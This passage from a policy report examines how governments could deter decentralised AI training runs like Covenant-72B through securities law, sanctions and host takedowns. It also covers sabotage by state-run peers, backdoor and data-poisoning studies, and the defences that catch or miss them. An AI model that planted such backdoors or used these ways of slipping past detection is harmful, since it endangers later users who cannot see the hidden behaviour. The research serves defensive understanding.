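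TAO could also qualify as a "digital commodity", a token that gets its value from a working network and from supply and demand, and that the SEC does not consider a security. The agencies named 18 examples, including Bitcoin, Ether and Solana's token. They mostly chose tokens that already had regulated futures contracts, so TAO's absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't qualify. A bigger obstacle is that the network must have no "central party", meaning a person or group with operational, economic or voting control. The foundation that runs Bittensor's block producers could count as one, and so could the holders of its upgrade keys. But the SEC may apply this requirement loosely, since Hedera's token is on the list and a council of large companies has run that network's main computers.

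### Why subnet tokens are more exposed

Subnet tokens fit the Howey test better than TAO does. Buyers put TAO into a pool, hold a token whose price depends on one project, and often know which team runs it. Covenant AI's subnet tokens fell in price after it left, partly because of its own selling but evidently also because buyers cared who was in charge.

The SEC would still have to identify an issuer. Bittensor's software creates the tokens and the pool sells them, so a buyer's TAO doesn't go to the subnet's owner. But the owner receives some of the new tokens. An owner that publishes a business plan with milestones, staff and funding, and sells its tokens to the public, looks much like the citrus grove company in SEC v. Howey. Under the SEC's interpretation, vague promises probably wouldn't be enough.

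A team can also end an investment contract by publicly abandoning the project. Covenant AI's announcement may have done this for Subnet 3, if an investment contract existed. The team would still be liable for earlier unregistered sales and any false statements.

### What the SEC has allowed so far

SEC staff have been lenient with networks that pay people for physical infrastructure. They have issued no-action letters, in which staff say they won't recommend enforcement if the applicant does what it has described. *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DePIN Token Distributions* (Cieplak, Dudek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such letter, issued in September 2025 to a foundation whose network lets anyone add high-performance communication links. The recipient was the DoubleZero Foundation, a Cayman Islands body with no members, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Issues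 No-Action Relief for DePIN DoubleZero*. The letter covers only automatic transfers of the foundation's token, 2Z, under the stated conditions. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce distinguished such tokens from traditional fundraising, according to The Block's *SEC grants DePIN project DoubleZero no-action relief over token distribution* (2025).

Fuse, whose business includes selling electricity, received a no-action letter that November. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for Fuse Crypto Token* (2025) notes that the staff gave no legal analysis. The law firm represented Fuse, so it had little reason to play down the letter's value. The SEC's (2025) running table of its crypto statements lists a letter of 3 November 2026 for Canton Coin, in which the staff agreed that the coin was a digital commodity and noted the applicant's statement that its network had no central party.

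Graphics processors are similar enough to communication links that a training network could make much the same request as DoubleZero. Bittensor would have trouble making Canton's statement about a central party. No training token appears to have received a no-action letter.

The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), a proposal from August, would exempt token offerings of up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million a year under a second exemption with its own conditions. The smaller exemption would also cover tokens paid as rewards for operating, governing or securing a network, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026) explains. That suggests the SEC thinks some rewards could involve investment contracts, since they would otherwise need no exemption. A subnet token has to be worth about $9.90 for peers to cover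 Covenant-72B's rent. If all 7,200 tokens a day counted toward the limit at that price, the subnet would reach $5 million in

5,000,000 ÷ (7,200 × 9.90) ≈ 70 days

which is less than the length of the run.

According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026), the proposal also contains a safe harbour that would let an issuer leave investment-contract status by certifying that it had completed or permanently stopped the managerial work it promised. The proposal was not in effect in August. *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert*, a German news article from November, quotes a former official's September estimate that final rules could take more than six months.

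### Why that leniency could end

Congress has not made the new approach permanent. The CLARITY Act would have divided crypto markets between the SEC and the CFTC. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* reports that the House passed it by 294 to 134 in July 2025, but that a Senate motion to take it up failed by 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, short of the 60 votes it needed. Most of the opposition came from Democrats, joined by a few Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). MeriTalk expects Elizabeth Warren, a crypto sceptic, to chair the Senate Banking Committee in the next Congress.

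Before the vote, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had called legislation "indispensable" in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets* because a "future rogue regulator" could undo the SEC's work. The agency has already reversed itself on Solana's and Cardano's tokens, which it described as securities in its 2023 lawsuit against the exchange Coinbase and listed as digital commodities in 2026. Private investors can also sue without waiting for the SEC, and courts must apply *Howey* whatever the agency's current view.

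The trading app Robinhood dropped both tokens within weeks of the 2023 lawsuit, long before any court had ruled on them. Solana's token fell sharply in June, but by December it was worth several times its June price, and Solana's network kept running throughout. A similar accusation against TAO might cost peers a good part of their income for a few weeks, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a run that had savings.

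### How European rules differ

In the European Union, older securities laws cover tokens that work like shares or bonds, and the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers most others. Anyone who offers a token covered by MiCA to the public, or asks a trading platform to list it, must generally publish a "white paper" describing the project and its risks. Regulators can enforce this requirement without showing, as the Howey test requires, that buyers were relying on a manager.

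MiCA exempts offers of tokens that are created automatically as a reward for maintaining a blockchain or validating transactions. Training a model is neither, so the exemption may not cover subnet tokens. If nobody qualifies as the offeror, a regulator can turn to the trading platforms, which need a licence to serve EU customers and must ensure that many of the tokens they list have a white paper. A national regulator can suspend an offer or trading for up to 30 working days at a time if it reasonably suspects a breach.

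None of these powers forbids training. If every exchange in the United States and the EU delisted TAO, peers who needed to pay rent would have to sell it elsewhere.

### Sanctions on people

Sanctions can reach further, because they forbid other people from dealing with the target. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. An executive order then describes who qualifies for sanctions, and the Treasury adds names to a public list. Americans must freeze any of a listed person's property that they hold, and stop supplying that person with goods, money or services. The same rules apply to any company at least half owned by listed persons.

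A sanctions listing could partly make up for the lack of a law against contributing to a training run. If the Treasury listed a foreign organiser, American peers who kept training for it would be supplying a service to a listed person. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on someone who didn't know about the listing. In 2025 the maximum per violation was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

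The Treasury can sanction a target without first winning a trial. It must have evidence that the target meets the executive order's criteria, but the evidence can be classified, and courts review the decision only afterwards and with considerable deference. Once a suitable order is in force, a listing can take effect the day it is published. The existing order on cyberattacks doesn't cover simply training a language model, so the Treasury would need a new order unless the organisers had done something else that qualified.

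The emergency law applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it is a poor tool against a purely American collective. It also protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films. The Treasury reads this protection as covering only finished material, so organisers would have a better claim to it for published weights than for training still in progress.

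### Wallets, tokens and the companies that enforce a listing

Since 2018 the Treasury has included cryptocurrency addresses with some of the names on its sanctions list. The owner of a listed address can create another in seconds, but the public ledger shows where the tokens went, and exchanges pay specialist firms to follow them. Listing an address therefore makes the owner's tokens harder to sell for ordinary money, though the owner can still transfer them.

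Governments have also banned dealings in particular tokens. In March 2018 President Trump prohibited Americans from dealing in the petro, a digital currency issued by Venezuela's government. In October 2025 the EU banned transactions in A7A5, a token backed by Russian roubles. Both bans were part of existing sanctions campaigns against a state. No government is known to have sanctioned a training token.

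Private companies apply a sanctions listing quickly, and sometimes more broadly than the law requires. After the Treasury listed Tornado Cash in August 2022, the issuer of the USDC dollar token froze about $75,000 in the listed addresses. GitHub, a website for sharing software, took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. It restored the code in September, after the Treasury said people were free to publish it.

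Covenant-72B would have been easy to disrupt in the same way if its organiser had been foreign and on the sanctions list. Cloudflare, as an American company, would have had to stop serving the organiser. American hosting companies would have had good reason to ask what their customers' servers were doing. Foreign hosts with American banks or customers might have done the same, since the Treasury can penalise foreigners who cause Americans to break sanctions.

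Sanctioning Bittensor's block-producing foundation would probably do more damage than sanctioning a single organiser. Every TAO transfer uses the foundation's services, so cautious American exchanges might drop the token. This would work only if the foundation had a sufficient foreign connection. It would also hurt everyone else who uses the network, including holders who have nothing to do with training.

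### What nobody owns

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that nobody can change. The court held that they were not property because no one could own them or stop others from using them.

This reasoning would not protect most of a training network's central parts. Bittensor's code has upgrade keys, and Psyche's coordinator probably has one too. Servers, storage accounts, domain names and tokens in a wallet all have owners. Even when nobody can change a contract, somebody usually controls the other parts of the system it runs in.

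The ruling would most clearly protect an unchangeable program that kept a list of peers or set the training schedule. An organiser could make a program unchangeable by destroying its upgrade key, but would then be unable to fix bugs or respond to problems during a run. Open-source code and downloaded weights are also hard for anyone to withdraw, though each copy sits on a machine that has an owner. The ruling binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it doesn't prevent the Treasury from adding the people who run a network to its sanctions list.

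### Can compliance end the penalty?

Sanctions can work as a bargaining tool when the target can do what the government wants. The Treasury listed the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018 because the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. It repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to cut ties while the company negotiated, then removed Rusal from the list in January 2019, after Deripaska gave up his majority stake in its parent company. A foundation that controls a subnet could negotiate in the same way, but the holders of a banned token mostly couldn't, because they don't control the training.

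| Power | Whom it reaches | What the state must show | Speed | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawsuit | Issuers, promoters and exchanges | An unregistered, non-exempt sale that meets the Howey test | Days for an emergency order, years for a contested case | Settlement, registration or an exemption |
| MiCA suspension | Offerors and trading platforms in the EU | Reasonable suspicion of a breach | Potentially days | Correcting the breach |
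| Sanctions on a person | The organiser and those who deal with it | That the organiser meets an executive order's criteria | Same day, once the order exists | A licence or removal from the list |
| Sanctions on a wallet | The owner and those who handle its tokens | A listed person's interest in the wallet | Same day, once the order exists | Removal, if the owner complies |
| Ban on a token | Holders and exchanges | A legal basis for the ban, usually a link to a sanctioned state or group | As soon as the ban takes effect | Lifting the ban, which individual holders can't earn |

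A token issuer can comply fully with securities law by registering its sales and then keep training, so an SEC settlement may not satisfy a government whose real concern is AI. The SEC could ask for more in negotiations, but a demand to abandon a model would have little to do with protecting investors, and a company with good lawyers would probably fight it.

### Do regulated funds make a network easier to pressure?

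Two American asset managers want to sell funds that hold TAO. Grayscale filed for an exchange-traded product on 30 December 2025 (Thuo, 2025, *Grayscale files to list Bittensor TAO ETP on NYSE Arca*). Bitwise planned to hold about 60% of its fund directly in TAO and the rest in another product that holds TAO, according to *Wall Street's First Decentralized AI Bet* (2026), a blog post by the crypto company BlockEden.xyz. The company expected an SEC decision in August.

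August passed, and Grayscale was still amending its application on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Grayscale Amends Bittensor Trust Filing for Planned NYSE Arca Listing* (2026) reports that the filing gave no date for exchange trading. No approval or rejection of either fund appears to be public. Shares in Grayscale's existing trust already trade in a less regulated market. On the day of the amendment, they cost about 22% more than the TAO behind them.

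Such funds could bring new buyers to TAO, and a government could threaten to take that demand away. A fund's tokens would also be easy to find. CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* names BitGo Bank & Trust as the main custodian and Coinbase Custody as an additional one, both American companies. The wish for a fund's approval may also affect how a network is run. BlockEden.xyz's *The First AI-Crypto ETF Race* (2026) argued in April that Grayscale would have to address Bittensor's centralisation after Covenant AI's departure.

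But that pressure would fall first on the fund's shareholders, who have no say in what Bittensor's peers train. Both they and the fund's manager would have a reason to oppose sanctions on the network. The financial industry already lobbies on crypto rules. *Pass the framework, test the restrictions* (Castro and Kim, 2026) lists BlackRock and Fidelity among the supporters of the CLARITY Act's final draft. Managers can also sue. Grayscale did so when the SEC refused to let it turn its Bitcoin trust into an exchange-traded fund, and in August 2023 an appeals court ruled that the refusal was arbitrary because the SEC had approved similar Bitcoin futures funds. Five months later, the SEC approved the first exchange-traded funds holding Bitcoin itself.

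The SEC has since given up some of its discretion over new funds. Under general standards approved in September 2025, an exchange can list a crypto fund without a separate SEC decision if, for example, a futures contract on the token has traded on a suitable regulated market for at least six months. Grayscale intends to use those standards once TAO qualifies, according to CoinGape. A government would then have few legal grounds to delay the fund because of what Bittensor's peers were training.

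## Could a state spoil a run by joining it?

Securities law and sanctions work only against a named person, company or asset. Joining a permissionless run takes nothing but suitable hardware and an account, so a government can take part as easily as anyone else. Its peers could then try to:

- Slow the run, by wasting the other peers' time or computing power.
- Lower the model's quality, by sending updates that make it worse in general.
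- Plant hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when a request contains a trigger such as a rare word.

Slowing a run or spoiling its model denies the organisers some or all of what they worked for. A backdoored model still works, so it denies them nothing unless they or their users suspect the backdoor.

### What a place in the average costs

Each round of Covenant-72B's training averaged at most 20 peers' updates, so one accepted peer supplied about a twentieth of the average. To keep its place, a peer needed at least eight B200 processors doing useful work, which would have rented for about $108,000 over 90 days. Holding 11 of the 20 places would have cost a state about $1.2 million, a small sum for a government, and the network would have paid some of it back in tokens.

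Registering more names would not have made this cheaper, because Gauntlet's scoring favours a few strong peers over many weak ones.

The state would also have had to help the run. A peer keeps its place by sending updates that improve the model, and Covenant-72B had about three empty places in an average round. Suppose a state's peer filled one of them, worked honestly for 80 days and then sabotaged the run, and the organisers went back to a checkpoint from a week earlier. They would lose seven days, but the state's peer, as one of 18, would have contributed the equivalent of about four and a half days of the whole group's work. The state would therefore have delayed the model by less than three days.

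Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) suggest a stricter entry rule in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. A newcomer must prove that it has computed honestly over many consecutive steps before any of its work counts. This ties an attacker's influence to its computing power, however many identities it uses, though they describe the rule as a heuristic.

A state could gain more influence by buying enough stake to become the leading scoring validator, which chooses all the updates. But the purchase would be visible on the ledger, and peers could presumably switch to another validator's list if they noticed the model getting worse.

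### How Gauntlet catches bad updates

Gauntlet's main test is whether an update lowers the loss. This detects crude sabotage because a damaging update makes the model's predictions worse, and measuring that takes far less computing power than training.

The test for copied work, which compares assigned with unassigned text, feeds a running record for each peer:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

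γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly old results fade. The sign is +1 when the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 when it helps more on the random text. An honest peer's μ therefore stays positive, while a copier's drifts towards zero. The validator multiplies μ by the peer's long-term rating to get the peer's final score, so copied work earns almost nothing. Sending one update from two accounts also fails, because each account has different text to train on.

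The validator runs quick checks on every peer it currently accepts. In the design that Lidin and colleagues published in 2025, each failure multiplies the peer's μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value. A peer that arrives late or falls out of sync soon loses its place.

Scaling updates before averaging them keeps a single enormous one from dominating the result. In a plain average of 16 updates of size 1 and one of size 1,000, the large one would account for 98% of the total. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates relative to their median size. If that reduces the large update to size 1, it counts for a seventeenth of the total, like each of the others.

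Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can still miss two kinds of attack. A peer might send one bad update before its score falls, although scaling limits the harm. It might also do damage that the tests don't measure. The second gap matters more for backdoors, because ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger, so an update that left ordinary predictions intact could pass the loss test. No published study appears to have tested Gauntlet against a deliberate backdoor.

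### Averages that tolerate malicious peers

Gauntlet depends on an honest validator, but other researchers have tried to make the averaging itself safe. Suppose five peers propose changes to one weight of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −50. The mean is −9.2, far from what four of the five proposed, while the median is 1.0. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) cites an earlier finding that no linear average can withstand malicious peers if their updates can be arbitrarily large.

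Gorbunov and colleagues use a compromise between the mean and the median called CenteredClip. It looks for the point x at which

Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

where gᵢ is peer i's gradient and ‖gᵢ − x‖ is its distance from x. Each gradient pulls x towards itself, but the pull can never exceed τ. A gradient a thousand times farther away than the rest therefore has no more influence than one at distance τ.

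Attackers can respond by keeping their gradients close to the honest ones and doing a little harm at every step. To catch them, the system uses a random draw that attackers can't predict to pick peers who recalculate other peers' gradients. Everyone has the same data and knows which part each peer used, so an honest gradient should match exactly. If a checker accuses a peer, the other peers repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

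The main experiment trained an image classifier on 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved well for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at once, using one of six methods. With strong clipping and one checker per step, training recovered from five of the methods. Recovering from the sixth, in which the attackers coordinated small shifts, required two checkers. The system usually banned every attacker within 150 steps.

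A rough calculation shows why that was enough. With one checker, a given attacker had a 1 in 16 chance of being examined at each step and a 9 in 15 chance that the checker was honest, or 3.75% overall. Its chance of surviving 150 steps was

(1 − 0.0375)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.3%

The researchers repeated the test on a small language model, again with seven malicious machines out of 16. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to train a new one to the same point.

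Using two of 16 peers as checkers takes up an eighth of the computing power and would stretch a 90-day run to about 103 days. A state could therefore slow a run without joining it, if the organisers feared infiltration enough to add the checks. The method also works only if most peers are honest and the run prescribes the exact calculation each peer must perform. Gauntlet deliberately lets peers improve on the standard training program, so it can't simply compare their results with a recalculation.

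### When each peer holds part of the model

Splitting a model among peers creates another weakness, because one bad intermediate result can corrupt everything downstream, and the averaging methods above don't check the messages carrying these results. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence developed at Pluralis. Trusted verifiers sit between the parts of the model, keep a running average of normal messages, and flag any peer whose messages differ too much from it.

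The tests of SENTINEL used a model of 600 million parameters, split into 16 parts with eight peers each. Without the verifiers, some attacks raised the final loss from 3.8 to more than 10. In the hardest mixed test, three of every eight peers were malicious and used various methods. SENTINEL found 87% to 92% of the malicious peers, and the final loss stayed within about 0.01 of the loss in an unattacked run.

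In separate tests with fewer attackers, SENTINEL missed some attack methods completely, but those raised the loss to 3.99 at most. An attacker that wants to stay hidden can apparently do little damage, at least to overall quality. False alarms may help the attacker somewhat, since 8% to 18% of the peers that SENTINEL flagged in the mixed test were honest. They also increased when more than 60% of the malicious peers acted together, as a state's peers presumably would.

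The defence assumes that most peers holding each part are honest, which a split model makes harder to guarantee. Suppose a state supplied a quarter of those 128 peers and the organisers assigned everyone at random. The chance that it would hold at least half the places in a given part is about 11%. Across 16 parts, the chance of this happening at least once is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁶ ≈ 85%

With a full copy on every peer, the state would need half the whole group.

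SENTINEL also needs honest peers for the first and last parts, and it begins with 1,000 steps that include only honest peers. Long, Pluralis's founder and a co-author of the SENTINEL paper, had written in 2024 that a network able to withstand malicious peers should have no master node. Trusted verifiers don't meet that standard, and a state could seize them too.

The Pluralis team studied attacks meant to disrupt training, whereas Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues studied a hidden attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026). They split an existing one-billion-parameter model into four parts and gave the attacker only the second, with no direct access to the training text. They then trained the model on conversations about finance.

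The loss on test data, the usual measure of progress, hardly changed, so it did not reveal the backdoor. But when a harmful request included the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

This is good evidence that a peer can plant a backdoor without controlling the data or the whole model. It is weaker evidence about a large open run, because the attacker held the only copy of a quarter of a small, finished model and knew which quarter it was. In a collective like Agora, other peers would hold copies of the same part, and averaging would presumably dilute any one peer's changes.

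### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Peers in decentralised reinforcement learning can exchange written answers instead of gradients. A simple program rewards each answer, typically by checking its format and final result. The same reward applies to every word, so training also encourages any unwanted material in a correct answer.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this with groups of four models, one of them malicious. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on mathematics or programming problems. They ran each experiment five times and measured what the honest models learned over 100 rounds. They also tested two defences. One was a probability check, which rejected an answer if any of its words was not among the shared model's 50 most likely choices. The other used a separate model with 14 billion parameters to check each answer for malicious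 content.

| Behaviour the attacker taught | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Treating 2 and 2 as making 5 | About 90% of relevant answers | Did not stop it | Models learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
| Using a code library controlled by an outsider | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
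| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The probability check missed the false sum because a small model already gives "5" a reasonable probability of being the next word. Neither defence could detect answers that were correct but too long, though a length limit would help. This attack lowers the model's value by making it more expensive to use, but doesn't reduce its accuracy.

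The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good answers in a separate test, though it let through fewer than 4% of the poisoned ones. Hiding the correct answers from the peers did not prevent the attacks. Having several peers answer each question may be a better precaution, since the phrase attack failed in that arrangement when the malicious share was very low.

The attackers in these tests did not try to fool the defences, so a real attacker might do better. Blagoev and Ersoy work for Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, so they have some reason to present the problem as solvable, but they also published an attack that their own defences could not stop.

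### A small number of documents may be enough

A state might not need to join at all if it can get its own documents into the training text. Researchers from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would become impractical for large models.

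Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

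Covenant AI took most of its training text from a public collection of web pages, so this finding applies to its model as much as to one trained in a data centre. If the same number of documents were enough for a 72-billion-parameter model, they would make up about 0.00004% of its training text. That is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters and the main ones used a backdoor that only made the model produce nonsense.

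The number also shouldn't be applied to a single peer's private data, because the poisoned documents in the experiments affected the model directly. A collective averages each peer's compressed update with many others, and the organisers decide which text everyone should use.

Later training may not remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed models through every stage of training into agents that operate a computer's command line. Backdoors from the first stage survived even though all the later training data were clean. Organisers who fine-tune a collective's model themselves therefore can't assume that they have removed any backdoor.

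### What operators have seen

Most of the cheating that operators describe is done for money. Long notes that paying for computation gives peers a clear incentive to fake it. In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*, Covenant AI's founder recalls that early participants behaved unpredictably, and the article describes them as free to experiment, attack or exploit the rules. He concluded "Don't fight your miners", meaning that the rules should make useful work the most profitable choice.

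Lidin and colleagues report that Gauntlet filtered out submissions that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies. A typical round left out seven or eight updates, but that number doesn't measure cheating because it also includes honest peers' weaker updates and any beyond the limit of 20.

The tests that organisers already use to catch cheats give some protection against a state, which would have to pass them too. Incentives work less well on a government. A peer that wants tokens will stop cheating if honest work pays better, but a government can afford to lose every token, so the organisers would have to detect and exclude it.

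Routine cheating also helps hide sabotage, because organisers who find a bad update may blame a greedy participant or a faulty machine. That helps a state that wants to stay hidden, but other organisers may then learn nothing about the state's abilities from a successful operation.

### Secrecy, law and later users

A threat can deter only people who know about it before they start. If a government sabotages one run in secret, it may delay that model, but the next group has no reason to reconsider. If it reveals its method, the next group can prepare a defence. It could instead announce that it joins open runs but keep its method secret. Organisers might then add burdensome checks or stop admitting strangers, but only if they believed the government could get past their defences.

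American law makes such a public threat awkward. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage data or computer systems without authorisation, and permission to join a run probably doesn't include permission to damage it. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but doesn't itself authorise that work, and a court would have little basis for issuing a warrant against a run that breaks no law.

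The president could approve a covert action abroad, with a written finding and notice to Congress's intelligence committees. By statute, covert action is activity in which the government does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged, so it suits sabotage better than deterrence. A run may also have peers in a dozen countries, including allies whose computer-crime laws could apply.

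The harm to outsiders depends on the state's aim. Delaying the run mostly affects its organisers and peers. Making the model visibly worse does limited harm, because tests reveal the problem and people can choose another model. A backdoor mainly harms later users, who may include hospitals, schools or the government's own contractors. These users had no part in the decision to train the model and may not know where it came from.

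A backdoor would be a reckless form of denial because it could increase the danger that worried the government. The one that Ersoy and colleagues planted made a model answer harmful requests, and anybody who discovered the trigger could use it. A backdoor would also be a poor punishment, because the state couldn't remove it from copies that people had already downloaded and so would have nothing to offer the organisers in return for stopping.

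### Doubt about the model's integrity

Suspicion might deter more than damage, because it can reduce the value of a model that nobody has touched. A user has reason to avoid the model when

hH > V

where h is the chance of a hidden fault, H the loss it would cause, and V the advantage of using this model over the next best one. Suppose a company would save $200,000 by using it but could lose $10 million from a hidden fault. A 2% chance of a fault would be enough to put the company off. A hobbyist with $100 to gain and $100 to lose would ignore the same warning.

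Doubt therefore works best on organisers who want to attract cautious customers or investors, and has less effect on a group that wants the model for itself. Peers who receive tokens for each round may also not care what later users think, as long as the token keeps its price.

Record companies tried something similar when they hired firms to flood file-sharing networks with damaged copies of songs. *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang et al., 2005) found that such copies were pervasive among recent popular songs. File sharing continued anyway, partly through websites where comments and moderators warned people about fakes. But a backdoor in a model is harder to notice because it may never appear in ordinary use, whereas a listener can recognise a damaged song within seconds. Testing can reduce suspicion about a model but can't easily eliminate that suspicion.

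If a few hundred web pages can plant a backdoor, users also have some reason to suspect almost any model trained on web text, not just those trained by collectives. But a company that trains in its own data centre can at least control who contributes updates, and its customers know whom to sue. A permissionless run offers neither assurance, so a credible warning should hurt it more.

Doubt seems the better deterrent against organisers who need their model to be trusted, and a government can create it without corrupting anything. Officials could test open training systems with the organisers' consent, or build copies of their own, and publish the weaknesses they find. The UK AI Security Institute has already done similar work with Souly and colleagues. Their experiments, on models they had trained themselves, gave organisers and users a concrete reason to worry about poisoned text.

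## Can the code and the weights be withheld?

A government that can't spoil a training run might still try to keep the software and the finished model away from people who would use them. This gets harder as the files spread from a team's private storage to strangers' computers.

| Stage | In the case of Covenant-72B | Who could still withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Private development | Covenant AI and its collaborators developed the training method | The team, or a court that can reach it |
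| Public repository | Peers downloaded the training program | The code host, until enough people have copies |
| Package index | Bittensor's software was available through PyPI | The index, but only for new installations |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Covenant AI published the first ones in autumn 2025 | The team before release, and the host briefly afterwards |
| Final release | March 2026 | The same, with more people watching for it |
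| Copies | Other accounts and a second website | Nobody could withhold them all |

Withholding can work permanently only at the first stage, and a permissionless run can't stay there. Strangers can't train a model without the training program, so the organisers have to hand it out before the first round. A permissioned run could keep its code among partners who had signed contracts, and a government could try to stop a new training method from leaving the laboratory that invented it. It is too late to contain the methods behind Covenant-72B, because their inventors have published them.

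### Covenant-72B's releases and copies

Covenant AI put a first checkpoint on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models, during training. The page for the second checkpoint, *Covenant72B*, places it at 420 billion tokens, or 38% of the final total. At the run's average pace, training would have reached that point in mid-October 2025. This checkpoint scored 47.5% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for the finished model. If a state had stopped the run the day after the second checkpoint's release, anyone could still have downloaded a model with more than a third of its training complete.

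Lidin and colleagues published their report on 9 March 2026 and released intermediate, final and chat versions of the model under the Apache licence. That licence gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy, change and redistribute the files. Covenant AI therefore can't use copyright to recall the model, even if a government persuades it to try.

Copies have appeared elsewhere. One Hugging Face user has posted Lidin and colleagues' base model, and another has posted Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat*. GitCode, a Chinese site, also lists Lidin and colleagues' model. The two Hugging Face copies had only two and four downloads in a month, but they would become useful if the original page disappeared. An American order might remove both Hugging Face copies, but it would not bind GitCode.

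At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 145 gigabytes. It fits on a memory card, and someone with a 500-megabit connection can download it in about 40 minutes. Suppose a state could find and delete any given copy with 99% probability. The chance that no copy survived would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% if there were 100 copies

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% if there were 1,000

One surviving copy is enough to start again. If somebody recorded the original file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, the copy's owner can also prove to users that nobody has altered the weights.

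### What the hosts can do

PyPI, the Python package index, can quarantine a project. The index then offers none of the project's files (PyPI, 2025). People can no longer install the project in the normal way, and its owner can't change it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). An administrator can later restore the project or delete it. PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one, whose owner had fixed a breach of the rules.

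PyPI built its quarantine tool to stop malware, and using it on working training software would be new. If PyPI quarantined Bittensor's package, newcomers and anyone setting up a new machine would have to get it elsewhere. Existing installations would keep working. The standard installer accepts files from other websites, so the organisers could publish a new download address within hours.

GitHub can restrict people as well as projects. In 2019 it cut off users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from private repositories and paid services to comply with American sanctions, but left public repositories open to them. It restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after the Treasury gave it a licence. Such restrictions make it harder for a team to work together in private, but they don't stop anyone from copying public code. GitHub went further in 2022, when it removed Tornado Cash's code for several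 weeks.

Hugging Face can remove a model or gate it, requiring users to request access before downloading. It did both in June 2022 to GPT-4chan, a model a researcher had trained on posts from an offensive message board. The next year, the instructions for a popular program for running models at home still included directions for finding it elsewhere.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in August 2026. Hugging Face was already subject to American court orders, so the sale adds little legal power. It may add informal pressure, because Nvidia needs export licences for some of its chips and so has reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant them.

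### What happened after the LLaMA leak

The best-documented attempt to withdraw a large model failed. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, whose biggest version had 65 billion weights, and offered it only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights.

Meta started sending takedown requests within days. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one user's repository had gone offline after such a request. By then the model was available through several torrents, according to the news site CyberScoop. A torrent has no central host to send a notice to. A state could collect the downloaders' internet addresses, but it would then have to pursue each downloader individually.

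On 20 March Meta targeted a GitHub project called llama-dl, which contained a script for downloading the weights. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), Meta named only that project but said, based on a sample, that most of its copies broke the law too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, which included only copies it had recorded as descending from the same project. If someone had uploaded the script again from their own computer, the notice would not have covered that copy.

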